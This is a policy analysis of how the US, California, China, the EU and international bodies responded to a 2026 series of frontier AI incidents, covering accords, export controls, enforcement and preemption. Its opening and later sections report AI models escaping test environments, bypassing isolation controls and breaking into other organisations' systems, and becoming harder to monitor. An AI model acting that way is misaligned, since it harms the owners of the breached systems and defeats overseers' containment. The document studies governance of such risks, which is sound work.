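By September the main worry had changed from misuse to accidents in testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

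Seventeen days later, on 29 September, Trump hosted technology leaders at the White House and signed two documents. One was an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The other was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement.

Trump and representatives of six companies signed the accord. Five were chief executives, namely Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. Reports therefore give different numbers. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) begins with the five chief executives, while Mascellino counts all six companies.

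Under the accord, each company should have four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls track a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that staff fix any problems.

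Much of this was already normal practice. Deutscher points out that leading companies had such controls, which sometimes failed, as when the model in the Hugging Face breach bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. The outside auditor is a more useful addition, which California's legislators had cut from SB 53 a year earlier.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people. The text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later. Unless that happens, a company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment, and the FTC might accuse it of deception if it had told customers it was complying.

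### California, Congress and China

Governor Newsom signed an executive order in September that asked state agencies and outside experts how to strengthen California's AI rules. They published their recommendations on 18 November. Newsom's term was about to end, so any new law would largely be the work of Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who promised to act in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes him as saying that public trust requires "verification, not pinky promises".

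AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI companies, wanted Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers instead of waiting. Its impatience is understandable, because if Becerra signed a bill in 2027, it would normally not bind companies until January 2028, about a year and a half after the Hugging Face breach.

Congress had several bills to consider. One from 2025 would have required tests of certain AI models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, had a full text by July, about three months after the Mythos announcement. In August, the Center for American Progress described that bill and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with frontier risks, and called for hearings after the summer break.

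Voters elected a new Congress on 3 November. The AI industry's political networks had spent heavily on the election, with poor results in competitive races. More proposals appeared that month, including the outline of the SAFE AI Act. Any bills the outgoing Congress didn't pass would expire when its term ended on 3 January 2027, so the November proposals had about two months at most, and their sponsors were probably thinking mainly of the next Congress.

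On the day of the American elections, an official of China's state planning agency promised to speed up the country's comprehensive AI law. The agency also plans safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Later that month the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

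Even an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading journal, does not have the force of law. China's legislature had been planning an AI law before any of these incidents, so the promise may have owed as much to that overdue project as to the summer's accidents.

### How long each response took

Governments rarely name the event that made them act, so the triggers in this table are the most likely ones. Where an event is dated only to the month, the table gives the shortest and longest possible gaps.

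| Likely trigger | Body | Instrument | Days to action | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos announcement, April | US president | Executive order, 2 June | 33–62 | No |
| Warning about Fable 5's safeguards | US Commerce Department | Export control letter, 12 June | Unclear, but 10 days after the June order | Yes, Anthropic only |
| Hugging Face breach, July | Governor of California | Executive order, September | 32–91 | No |
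| Hugging Face breach, July | US president and six companies | Voluntary accord, 29 September | 60–90 | No |
| Hugging Face breach, July | US FTC | Subpoenas, 14 October | 75–105 | Yes, Anthropic and OpenAI must supply documents |
| Hugging Face breach, July | UK government | Promise to consider using a cyber security bill, October | 62–122 | No |
| Hugging Face breach, July | Chinese planning agency | Promise of faster legislation, 3 November | 95–125 | No |
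| Hugging Face breach, July | California's agencies and experts | Recommendations, 18 November | 110–140 | No |
| Mythos announcement, April | US Congress | No frontier law by 5 December | More than 219 | No |

Executive branches took between a few weeks and a few months to act, while Congress passed no law on frontier AI. One person can sign an executive order, but a bill needs majorities in two chambers that may otherwise disagree.

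Only two of the responses bind companies, and in both cases an agency was using a power that it already had. Neither tells a company how to contain a model during testing, which is where the July accident happened. (The EU is missing from the table because its new enforcement powers began on 2 August under a timetable that lawmakers had agreed long before the breach.)

### The price of acting quickly

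The Commerce Department acted quickly by applying an old law in new ways, but it isn't clear that the law allows them. According to Mayer Brown, the June letter was new in several respects. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also counted the use of a model over the internet as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power.

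The letter's scope was also new. It relied on a provision about military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied to every foreigner, so even a Canadian civilian would have needed a licence. None of this proves that the letter was unlawful, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the department a factual basis for concern.

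Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on the grounds that the government had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by the company's law firm, Spencer Fane. The case ended without a ruling on whether the department was allowed to keep two leading models off the market, as it had for more than two weeks, and the department could try again.

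Critics also accuse the administration of contradicting itself, because the June order disclaims any compulsory licence for new models. The legal contradiction is smaller than it appears, because the disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models and the order leaves agencies' other legal powers unchanged. But a company deciding whether to join a "voluntary" programme will pay more attention to what happened to Anthropic than to the disclaimer's wording.

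*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal website Lawfare on 13 October, describes the result as a "de facto" licensing system. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles aren't independent. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached a similar conclusion by 26 June. The description fits June and July well, because one company lost its models until it made promises and another waited for approval before a general release. It is harder to say whether the system still worked this way by autumn, because the government kept the rules secret.

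Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In October Conner still couldn't say which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether developers could share a covered model with foreign governments. According to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about it in early November.

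Conner's last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute needs developers to share models with it before release. If the framework restricts such sharing, an American rule that British ministers can't read might limit what the institute can examine.

Keeping part of the framework secret is reasonable, because publishing a detailed hacking test could help attackers and let developers train their models to do badly on it. Those risks don't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it takes or how a company can appeal, because start-ups need that information to prepare.

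Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party, but not its opponent, early access to a powerful model before an election. The think tank opposes this administration and has no evidence that anything like this happened, but the risk exists under any president. Anthropic's history with the government also makes the June letter look worse. Bove recounts that earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The letter may have had nothing to do with that quarrel, but the government can't easily show this while the evidence is secret.

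Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order as typical of how the administration governs, with broad discretion for officials and little use of ordinary rulemaking. If so, a new statute wouldn't necessarily change how it governs. But Congress could pass an emergency power in advance, with conditions attached, so that the next emergency order could be just as quick and a judge would have standards to test it against. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Anthropic's June statement also supported a government power to block unsafe models under a transparent process set out in statute.

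### How well the accounts fit

The events of 2026 support a narrow version of the pacing problem, in which governments are slow to pass statutes but can apply existing ones quickly. The Commerce Department used a single letter to apply a 2018 law to products that didn't exist in 2018. This created legal doubt, as one would expect when officials rely on a law written with other things in mind.

Governments also acted after learning something, as the second account predicts. The June order deals almost entirely with hacking, the ability that Mythos had just demonstrated, and the September accord mentions models that enter systems in unintended ways. But stronger public evidence didn't lead to stronger federal measures. A disputed report about one model led to a compulsory order, while several confirmed accidents at three companies led to a voluntary accord. Officials may have had better secret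 evidence, or they may worry more about foreign spies than about accidents.

Trump's reason for cancelling the May ceremony directly shows a fear of falling behind China. Yet 22 days later his administration took Anthropic's most powerful models off the market, although China had done nothing similar. RANE warned that such moves could hand a victory to Chinese competitors. But the letter was aimed at foreigners, and keeping a hacking tool away from Chinese spies is itself a way of competing. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users in time. Rivalry with China thus seems to affect which restrictions the United States will accept, without ruling them all out.

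The evidence on company influence is mixed. The cut from 90 days to 30 was in the direction industry officials wanted, but BGR doesn't show that they caused it, and several companies had been willing to attend the signing of the stricter draft. In September the companies got an accord with no legal force. But Anthropic couldn't prevent the June letter, and OpenAI accepted a limited launch it disliked. Companies may have more influence over lasting rules, which officials negotiate for months, than over a minister's quick decisions.

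Reasoned restraint fits the federal response worst. The June letter met all of Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria for an extraordinary measure, because it restricted a product before any known serious harm, burdened customers who had done nothing wrong, and bypassed the normal rulemaking process. In its defence, the measure was short and easy to reverse. The FTC's subpoenas are much closer to what advocates of restraint recommend, since they use an established power to collect evidence before acting. But officials who had described existing law as sufficient then used it in a way that their own department's earlier opinions seemed to rule out, which suggests that it wasn't sufficient.

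### Why one year can't settle it

Congress passed no frontier AI law in 2026, but that does little to show which account is right. By early December, only about eight months had passed since the Mythos announcement, and even California and the EU needed roughly a year for their frontier rules.

Suppose, for illustration, that the pacing account implied a 98% chance that Congress would pass nothing in those eight months, and the account based on company influence implied 95%. Seeing no law would then shift the odds between them by only about 3%. The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos is more informative. If the account based on fear of moving first implied a 10% chance of such an event and the others implied 30%, the withdrawal would shift the odds against that account by a factor of three. But this is a single event, and the quarrel between the administration and Anthropic might explain it without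 any of the five accounts.

The responses are not independent of each other. Newsom presented California's plan as an answer to Trump's inaction, and British ministers had earlier delayed their bill partly to stay in line with Washington. Seven of the nine responses in the table come from the United States in an election year, when politicians have more reason to make announcements.

California may provide a better test in 2027 of whether companies can always get compulsory outside checks removed from bills. It will be harder to argue that they can if Becerra's bill keeps its checks. If legislators cut them again, a public record of who asked for each change would help show why.

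## Can one government regulate companies beyond its borders?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, where most governments that worry about their models have no authority. But frontier developers want foreign customers, staff and computer chips, which gives some of those governments a way to influence them.

### Three ways to reach a foreign developer

Governments most commonly regulate foreign companies by setting rules for access to their markets. Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is located. The European Commission says this includes developers that give their models away.

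A government can regulate a foreign developer only if the developer would rather comply than leave that government's market. Suppose a safety rule costs a developer $300 million a year, however many countries it sells in. The developer would comply to keep $2 billion in yearly profit from the EU, but it would leave a smaller country that brings in $100 million if that country were the only one with the rule. Once the developer is following the rule in the EU, though, obeying an identical rule in the smaller country would cost almost nothing extra, so it would stay there too.

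Britain is in roughly the smaller country's position. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, warns that companies may leave the British market if the UK requires something they don't already do. It recommends aligning British rules with the EU's requirements for the most powerful systems and with existing international commitments. A British law copied from the EU's would be less likely to drive companies away than an original one, but it would also add less protection.

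Companies sometimes follow one market's rules everywhere because offering a single version of a product is cheaper, which scholars call the Brussels effect. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, changed privacy policies around the world this way. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found only slight signs of the AI Act in the policies of language model providers. Only Mistral, a French company, referred to the act explicitly. This is weak evidence, because privacy policies don't usually describe safety measures, and the act's duties for these models had applied for only about three months. The effect probably depends on the duty. A developer that secures its model weights to satisfy the EU also protects people elsewhere, but it can easily prepare a document for European officials alone.

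A government can also act against offices, staff and data centres on its own territory. It can send in inspectors, question employees, seize money to pay a fine or order a data centre to switch off its computers. Britain has this kind of power over Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The company could move. Renting computers in another country is fairly easy, but persuading hundreds of researchers and their families to go there is much harder.

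Export controls can affect a developer that has no customers or staff in the country. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Netherlands restricts exports by ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Such controls can slow a foreign developer, but they don't make it test its models or report accidents. A government can also keep foreigners from using a finished model, as the United States did in June 2026, but this doesn't regulate how foreign companies develop their own models.

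| Means | Model sold in the country | Model used only inside a company abroad | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Can set conditions or block sales | Little effect, unless the company sells other models there | Can set conditions before release, but can't recall copies |
| Offices, staff and data centres | Can inspect and punish, if the company has any there | Only if some of the work happens there | Can punish a developer that has assets there, but can't recall copies |
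| Export controls | Can limit the chips behind it | Can slow its development | Can slow its development, but not its spread |

A model used only abroad is the hardest for the EU to regulate, because its developer never places it on the EU market. For example, a company on another continent might use an unreleased model to do AI research. If the model escaped and broke into a hospital's network in Lyon, the damage would be in the EU, but the AI Act's rules for models might never have applied to it. If the company sold an older model in Europe, the Commission could at least demand information about its security. If it sold nothing there, the EU would need help from the company's own government.

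The act can be harder to enforce when a developer publishes its model's weights. The open-source exemption in Article 2 is for AI systems, and the act's separate relief for open models excludes those with systemic risk, so a Chinese developer that publishes a very capable model in Europe has legal duties there. But if it has no European revenue or assets, the Commission may be unable to collect a fine, and people who have downloaded the model will still have it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the EU's Code of Practice encourages open developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because monitoring use afterwards is so difficult.

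Blocking an open model in one region may also deter law-abiding users more than criminals. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. A European hospital with careful lawyers would have avoided them, but a European criminal could have got a copy from someone outside Europe.

### How often developers hold models back

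Developers can respond to a rule by releasing a model late, which costs them less than leaving the market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, measures how often this has happened. The researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. They compared each model's availability in the EU and UK with its American release, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

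The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the 375 releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. That is about 41 and 26 releases, close to the study's total of 68 cases, so the study apparently counts a model twice if it was late in both places. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. It attributes nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, and the other three to neither. By that estimate, regulation was the main cause of a delayed or withheld release in about 7.5% of the 750 possible cases (375 releases in two markets).

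The main cause of these regulatory delays was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. Most of the delays had nothing to do with AI safety law. They affected models that handled images, sound or live video more than those limited to text. Britain's data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's, but delays were less common there. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, a government could reduce delays just by publishing guidance sooner.

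The UK never had to wait for the model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability, and the EU waited only once. The web app for Claude 3 Opus arrived there 71 days late, although European software developers could build on the model as soon as Americans could. Meta held back the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Delays have generally become rarer, and no public release in the first five months of 2026 was late in either market.

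*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. But the act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the eight years studied, and the Commission couldn't enforce them during that time. A company that faced no penalty had little reason to hold a model back. The study's results therefore can't be used to predict what developers will do now that they can be fined.

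The study has other limits. All four companies are American, so the results may not apply to Chinese developers or small ones. Companies' public explanations may exaggerate the role of regulation, since a company would rather blame EU rules than admit that its product wasn't ready. Most importantly for ministers, the study counts releases, not investment, so it wouldn't show whether a company that released every model in Europe on time had still built its next laboratory somewhere else.

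These results are mildly reassuring for governments afraid of regulating first. Europeans did lose some access because of regulation, but usually not to the best model, and Britain lost some access without having a frontier AI law. On access, the lone regulator in the earlier two-country example seems closer to the payoff of 2.5 than to 1. GovAI also suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation is. Putting off its bill did not protect Britain when US export controls took two of Anthropic's models offline.

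### The AI Office's first four months

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's accidents when its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Office also opened a complaint tool, a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, and another for businesses that build on other companies' models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The office could use these to learn about problems that a developer would prefer to keep quiet.

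Developers' record on an easier duty, publishing summaries of their training data, suggests that enforcement was needed. The act has required these summaries since August 2025, although models already on the market have longer to comply. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* assessed 39 summaries and counted another 20 that were still missing when enforcement began.

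The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. He describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

The European Commission asked AI developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described these questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It sent no safety questions to some developers because it had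 already been in close contact with them.

Virkkunen didn't name any companies at first, but in October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). So the EU can at least put formal questions to developers in both leading AI countries, which no American state has tried to do on this scale.

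OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

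Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January. The European Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Any case will have to deal with the act's exclusion of testing before release. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the act reaches that far. If the Commission's view prevails, a developer that sells one model in Europe might have to answer to European officials for how it tests others in California. Otherwise, the EU will probably have to amend the act to cover accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

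The Commission has several stronger steps available, some of them set out in the European Commission's *Article 93*:

1. If a company ignores a request for information, the Commission can issue a further one and fine the company for not answering it.
2. It can evaluate a model itself, and the developer must give it access.
3. It can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any safety commitments that result legally binding.
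4. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU.
5. It can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
6. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It doesn't have to take all of these steps or follow this order. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. Removing a popular model from the market would be a bigger threat, but a fine is usually more believable because removal would also cut off European businesses that depend on the model.

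In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called on EU leaders to use the full range of powers and to build up the EU's ability to check companies' claims about matters such as computing power and test results. That would take more people, since only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before enforcement began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

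The Commission needs good evidence for its first case, because if it lost in court, other developers would have less reason to take its requests seriously. That is a reason for four months of questions, even if they may seem timid after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. The spring of 2027 will be a better time to judge the Commission, because by then it will have had months to study the replies.

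### Preemption in the United States

American states also try to regulate companies outside their borders, but federal law can override state law through preemption. Congress can expressly replace state rules by statute, or a court can find that a state rule conflicts with a federal one.

A federal law can set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. Suppose Congress required developers to report accidents within five days. If this were a floor, New York could keep its limit of 72 hours, while California would have to shorten its usual limit of 15 days. If it were a ceiling, New York would have to accept the slower federal deadline. Congress could also forbid state reporting rules without creating a federal one, so neither state nor federal law would require developers to report accidents.

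Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 couldn't cancel state AI laws by itself, so he used indirect methods. He ordered a task force to challenge these laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override the states' standards, and asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

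In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long freeze on state AI rules from a budget bill. Lawmakers later kept federal preemption of state AI laws out of the annual defence bill as well. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that again asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would have kept their powers over children's safety, the location of data centres and their own purchases of AI tools. *Becoming Ungovernable* describes the framework as more of a political signal than a plan for legislation, because the boundary it draws between federal and state powers is so vague. Trade groups whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI praised the framework.

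Later proposals, including the FRONTIER Act and the draft that Anthropic circulated, offered some federal safety rules in exchange, but none had become law by early December. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. A preemption bill with no serious safety duties now looks unlikely to pass in 2027.

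The administration's lawsuits would also face a difficult precedent. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold in the state came from elsewhere. The court ruled that forcing farmers in other states to change their methods was not enough reason to strike the law down. A state still can't discriminate against companies from other states, but California's frontier AI law treats all developers alike.

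Disclosure rules are more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech and disinformation. A developer might argue that a compulsory safety plan is similar. California could answer that describing how a company secures its weights is much more factual than explaining what it counts as hate speech, and this seems a good answer.

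### One national rule or many state rules

The best argument for a national rule is that frontier models affect the whole country. Voters in Ohio have no say in California's law, though it influences the models people use in Ohio. The federal government also has classified information about foreign threats, and only it can negotiate with China. Fifty sets of definitions would also create a lot of paperwork. CSIS notes that states and countries still disagree about definitions and scope, and that these seemingly small details have often blocked legislation.

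So far, though, the laws on frontier models are less of a patchwork than the industry feared. New York rewrote its act to follow California's, and most of the remaining differences are easy to live with. A company that reports every accident within 72 hours meets both states' usual deadlines. There would be a serious conflict if one state required something that another prohibited, such as publishing a safety test in full, but the existing frontier laws don't do this. California's law even lets the state accept a suitable federal reporting rule in place of its own. (California isn't opposed to preemption in principle, since the same law stops its cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.)

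States, which CSIS calls "laboratories of democracy", can also try ideas before the whole country adopts them. California's definition of a reportable incident turned out to have a gap, which Congress can now avoid. If Congress had frozen state AI laws in 2025, it would have had no Californian law to learn from, and American developers would have had no binding duties designed for frontier models.

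On balance, a federal floor with common definitions would be better than either extreme. It would remove much of the duplicated paperwork and still let a state add audits or faster reporting. A federal ceiling could be justified if the federal rules were strong and officials enforced them. Overriding the states first and promising federal rules later would be the worst choice, because Congress has discussed such rules but has had trouble passing them.

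California has more influence over AI developers than other states because it can reach them through both their headquarters and their customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there, so the state can inspect records, protect whistleblowers and set rules for internal use, which the EU finds difficult. California's economy would also rank among the five largest in the world if it were a country. A developer that moved its headquarters to Texas would still want Californian customers, and many of its researchers might refuse to leave.

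Still, much of this influence depends on developers keeping their most important work in California. A company could keep its offices in San Francisco but run its unreleased models in a data centre in another state. California could still demand documents from the staff who managed the work, but its inspectors couldn't enter the data centre without the other state's help.

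## Can governments agree on a common limit and check it?

Foreign inspectors can enter a data centre only if the host government lets them in. A common limit on frontier models would therefore need the consent of the governments whose companies build them, and each would want proof that the others were complying. Diplomats have met many times about AI since 2023 but haven't agreed on a limit.

### What the meetings have produced

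Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India held the next three, the last in New Delhi in February 2026. Arab News' *AI joins list of global challenges on agenda for UN meeting* notes that the first three summits produced only non-binding pledges, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris pledge. As the Indian summit opened, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that it would probably not produce a meaningful agreement either, partly because it was too crowded; officials expected a quarter of a million people. A month later, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), also from Chatham House, found that no international institution had yet made substantial progress on governing AI.

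The most specific promises came from companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit the following February. Each would set a level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Four more signed later. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, so at least eight of the 20 missed the deadline.

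That count doesn't show whether the twelve followed their frameworks. Each company sets its own thresholds, which makes it hard for an outsider to prove that a company has broken its commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. That decision is difficult to reconcile with the Seoul promise, but no international body had the power to object.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The treaty obliges the states that ratify it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, and it lets each government choose how to apply the duties to private companies. It doesn't cover national defence or most research on systems that aren't yet available for use. OpenAI's tests in the summer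 of 2026 might have fallen under that research exclusion, although the exclusion doesn't apply to testing that could interfere with human rights.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Maria Ressa, a co-chair of the panel, told governments that they had given the world "its first standing independent scientific body on AI", according to a United Nations transcript. The Global Dialogue brought all 193 member states together in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising its evidence. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) points out that neither body aims to enforce a universal approach.

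| Date | Result | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, by 28 countries and the EU | Nothing |
| May 2024 | Seoul company commitments | Nothing by law; companies promised frameworks and thresholds |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention | States that ratify must protect human rights when they or companies use AI |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Nothing |
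| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | The panel must report; governments need not act on its reports |
| February 2026 | Voluntary statements in New Delhi | Nothing |
| September 2026 | US-China agreement on AI incidents | Both promised to set up a channel and hold talks |

### Why agreement is difficult

The UN usually negotiates by consensus, so a text has to satisfy the least willing government. Chatham House warns that this weakens agreements, and critics said the same of the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly can vote instead, but its resolutions don't bind states, and a treaty binds only those that join. So a majority could adopt a strict limit over American objections, but American developers wouldn't have to follow it.

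Very few countries host frontier developers. Tanner and colleagues, summarising the UN panel's report, say the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A treaty among all the other countries would therefore cover only about a tenth of that computing power. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to limit its companies by international agreement when it can regulate them at home. They overlook that an agreement could also limit Chinese developers, which a US law couldn't.

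Most governments have also had little part in earlier efforts. A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries belonged to none of the main international AI initiatives and only seven belonged to all of them (cited in UN News, 2025).

Governments also disagree about which problems to work on. The Global Dialogue's organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with infrastructure, skills and public services. Most other groups put safety first. A ministry with no computers to run AI on has good reason to ask for them even if it takes the dangers seriously. But the submissions suggest that poorer countries may want access to models and chips in return for supporting a limit. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar exchange, promising help with civilian nuclear power to states that gave up nuclear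 weapons.

Military AI is largely outside these talks. The UN panel and Dialogue deal with civilian uses, and Chatham House judged in 2025 that military AI was already too political for many countries to make progress on together. The same chips can train a military model or a commercial one, so a government could evade a treaty that exempted military work by labelling a training run military. If the treaty covered military work, armed forces would have to let foreigners check their data centres. The United States has been moving towards fewer restrictions on its own military use. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

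### The American and Chinese positions

Trump told the UN on 22 September that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the Department of Justice would watch AI closely. Kovac's *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026) notes that Trump compared the issue to climate change, on which he has also rejected international agreements.

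His administration does make international agreements that promote AI. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by the end of June. At the initiative's summit that month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

China presents itself as the more cooperative power. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. But Wilkinson and colleagues say China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, which a strict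 limit might require. As long as the United States refuses any limit, Xi can support one in principle without having to decide whether to admit inspectors.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two countries' leaders agreed on something narrower, a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. Shortly before the visit, their negotiators had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

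*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November" and called the subject "super intelligence", while the Chinese government said "in November" and called it AI. More importantly, neither passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for governments to report one.

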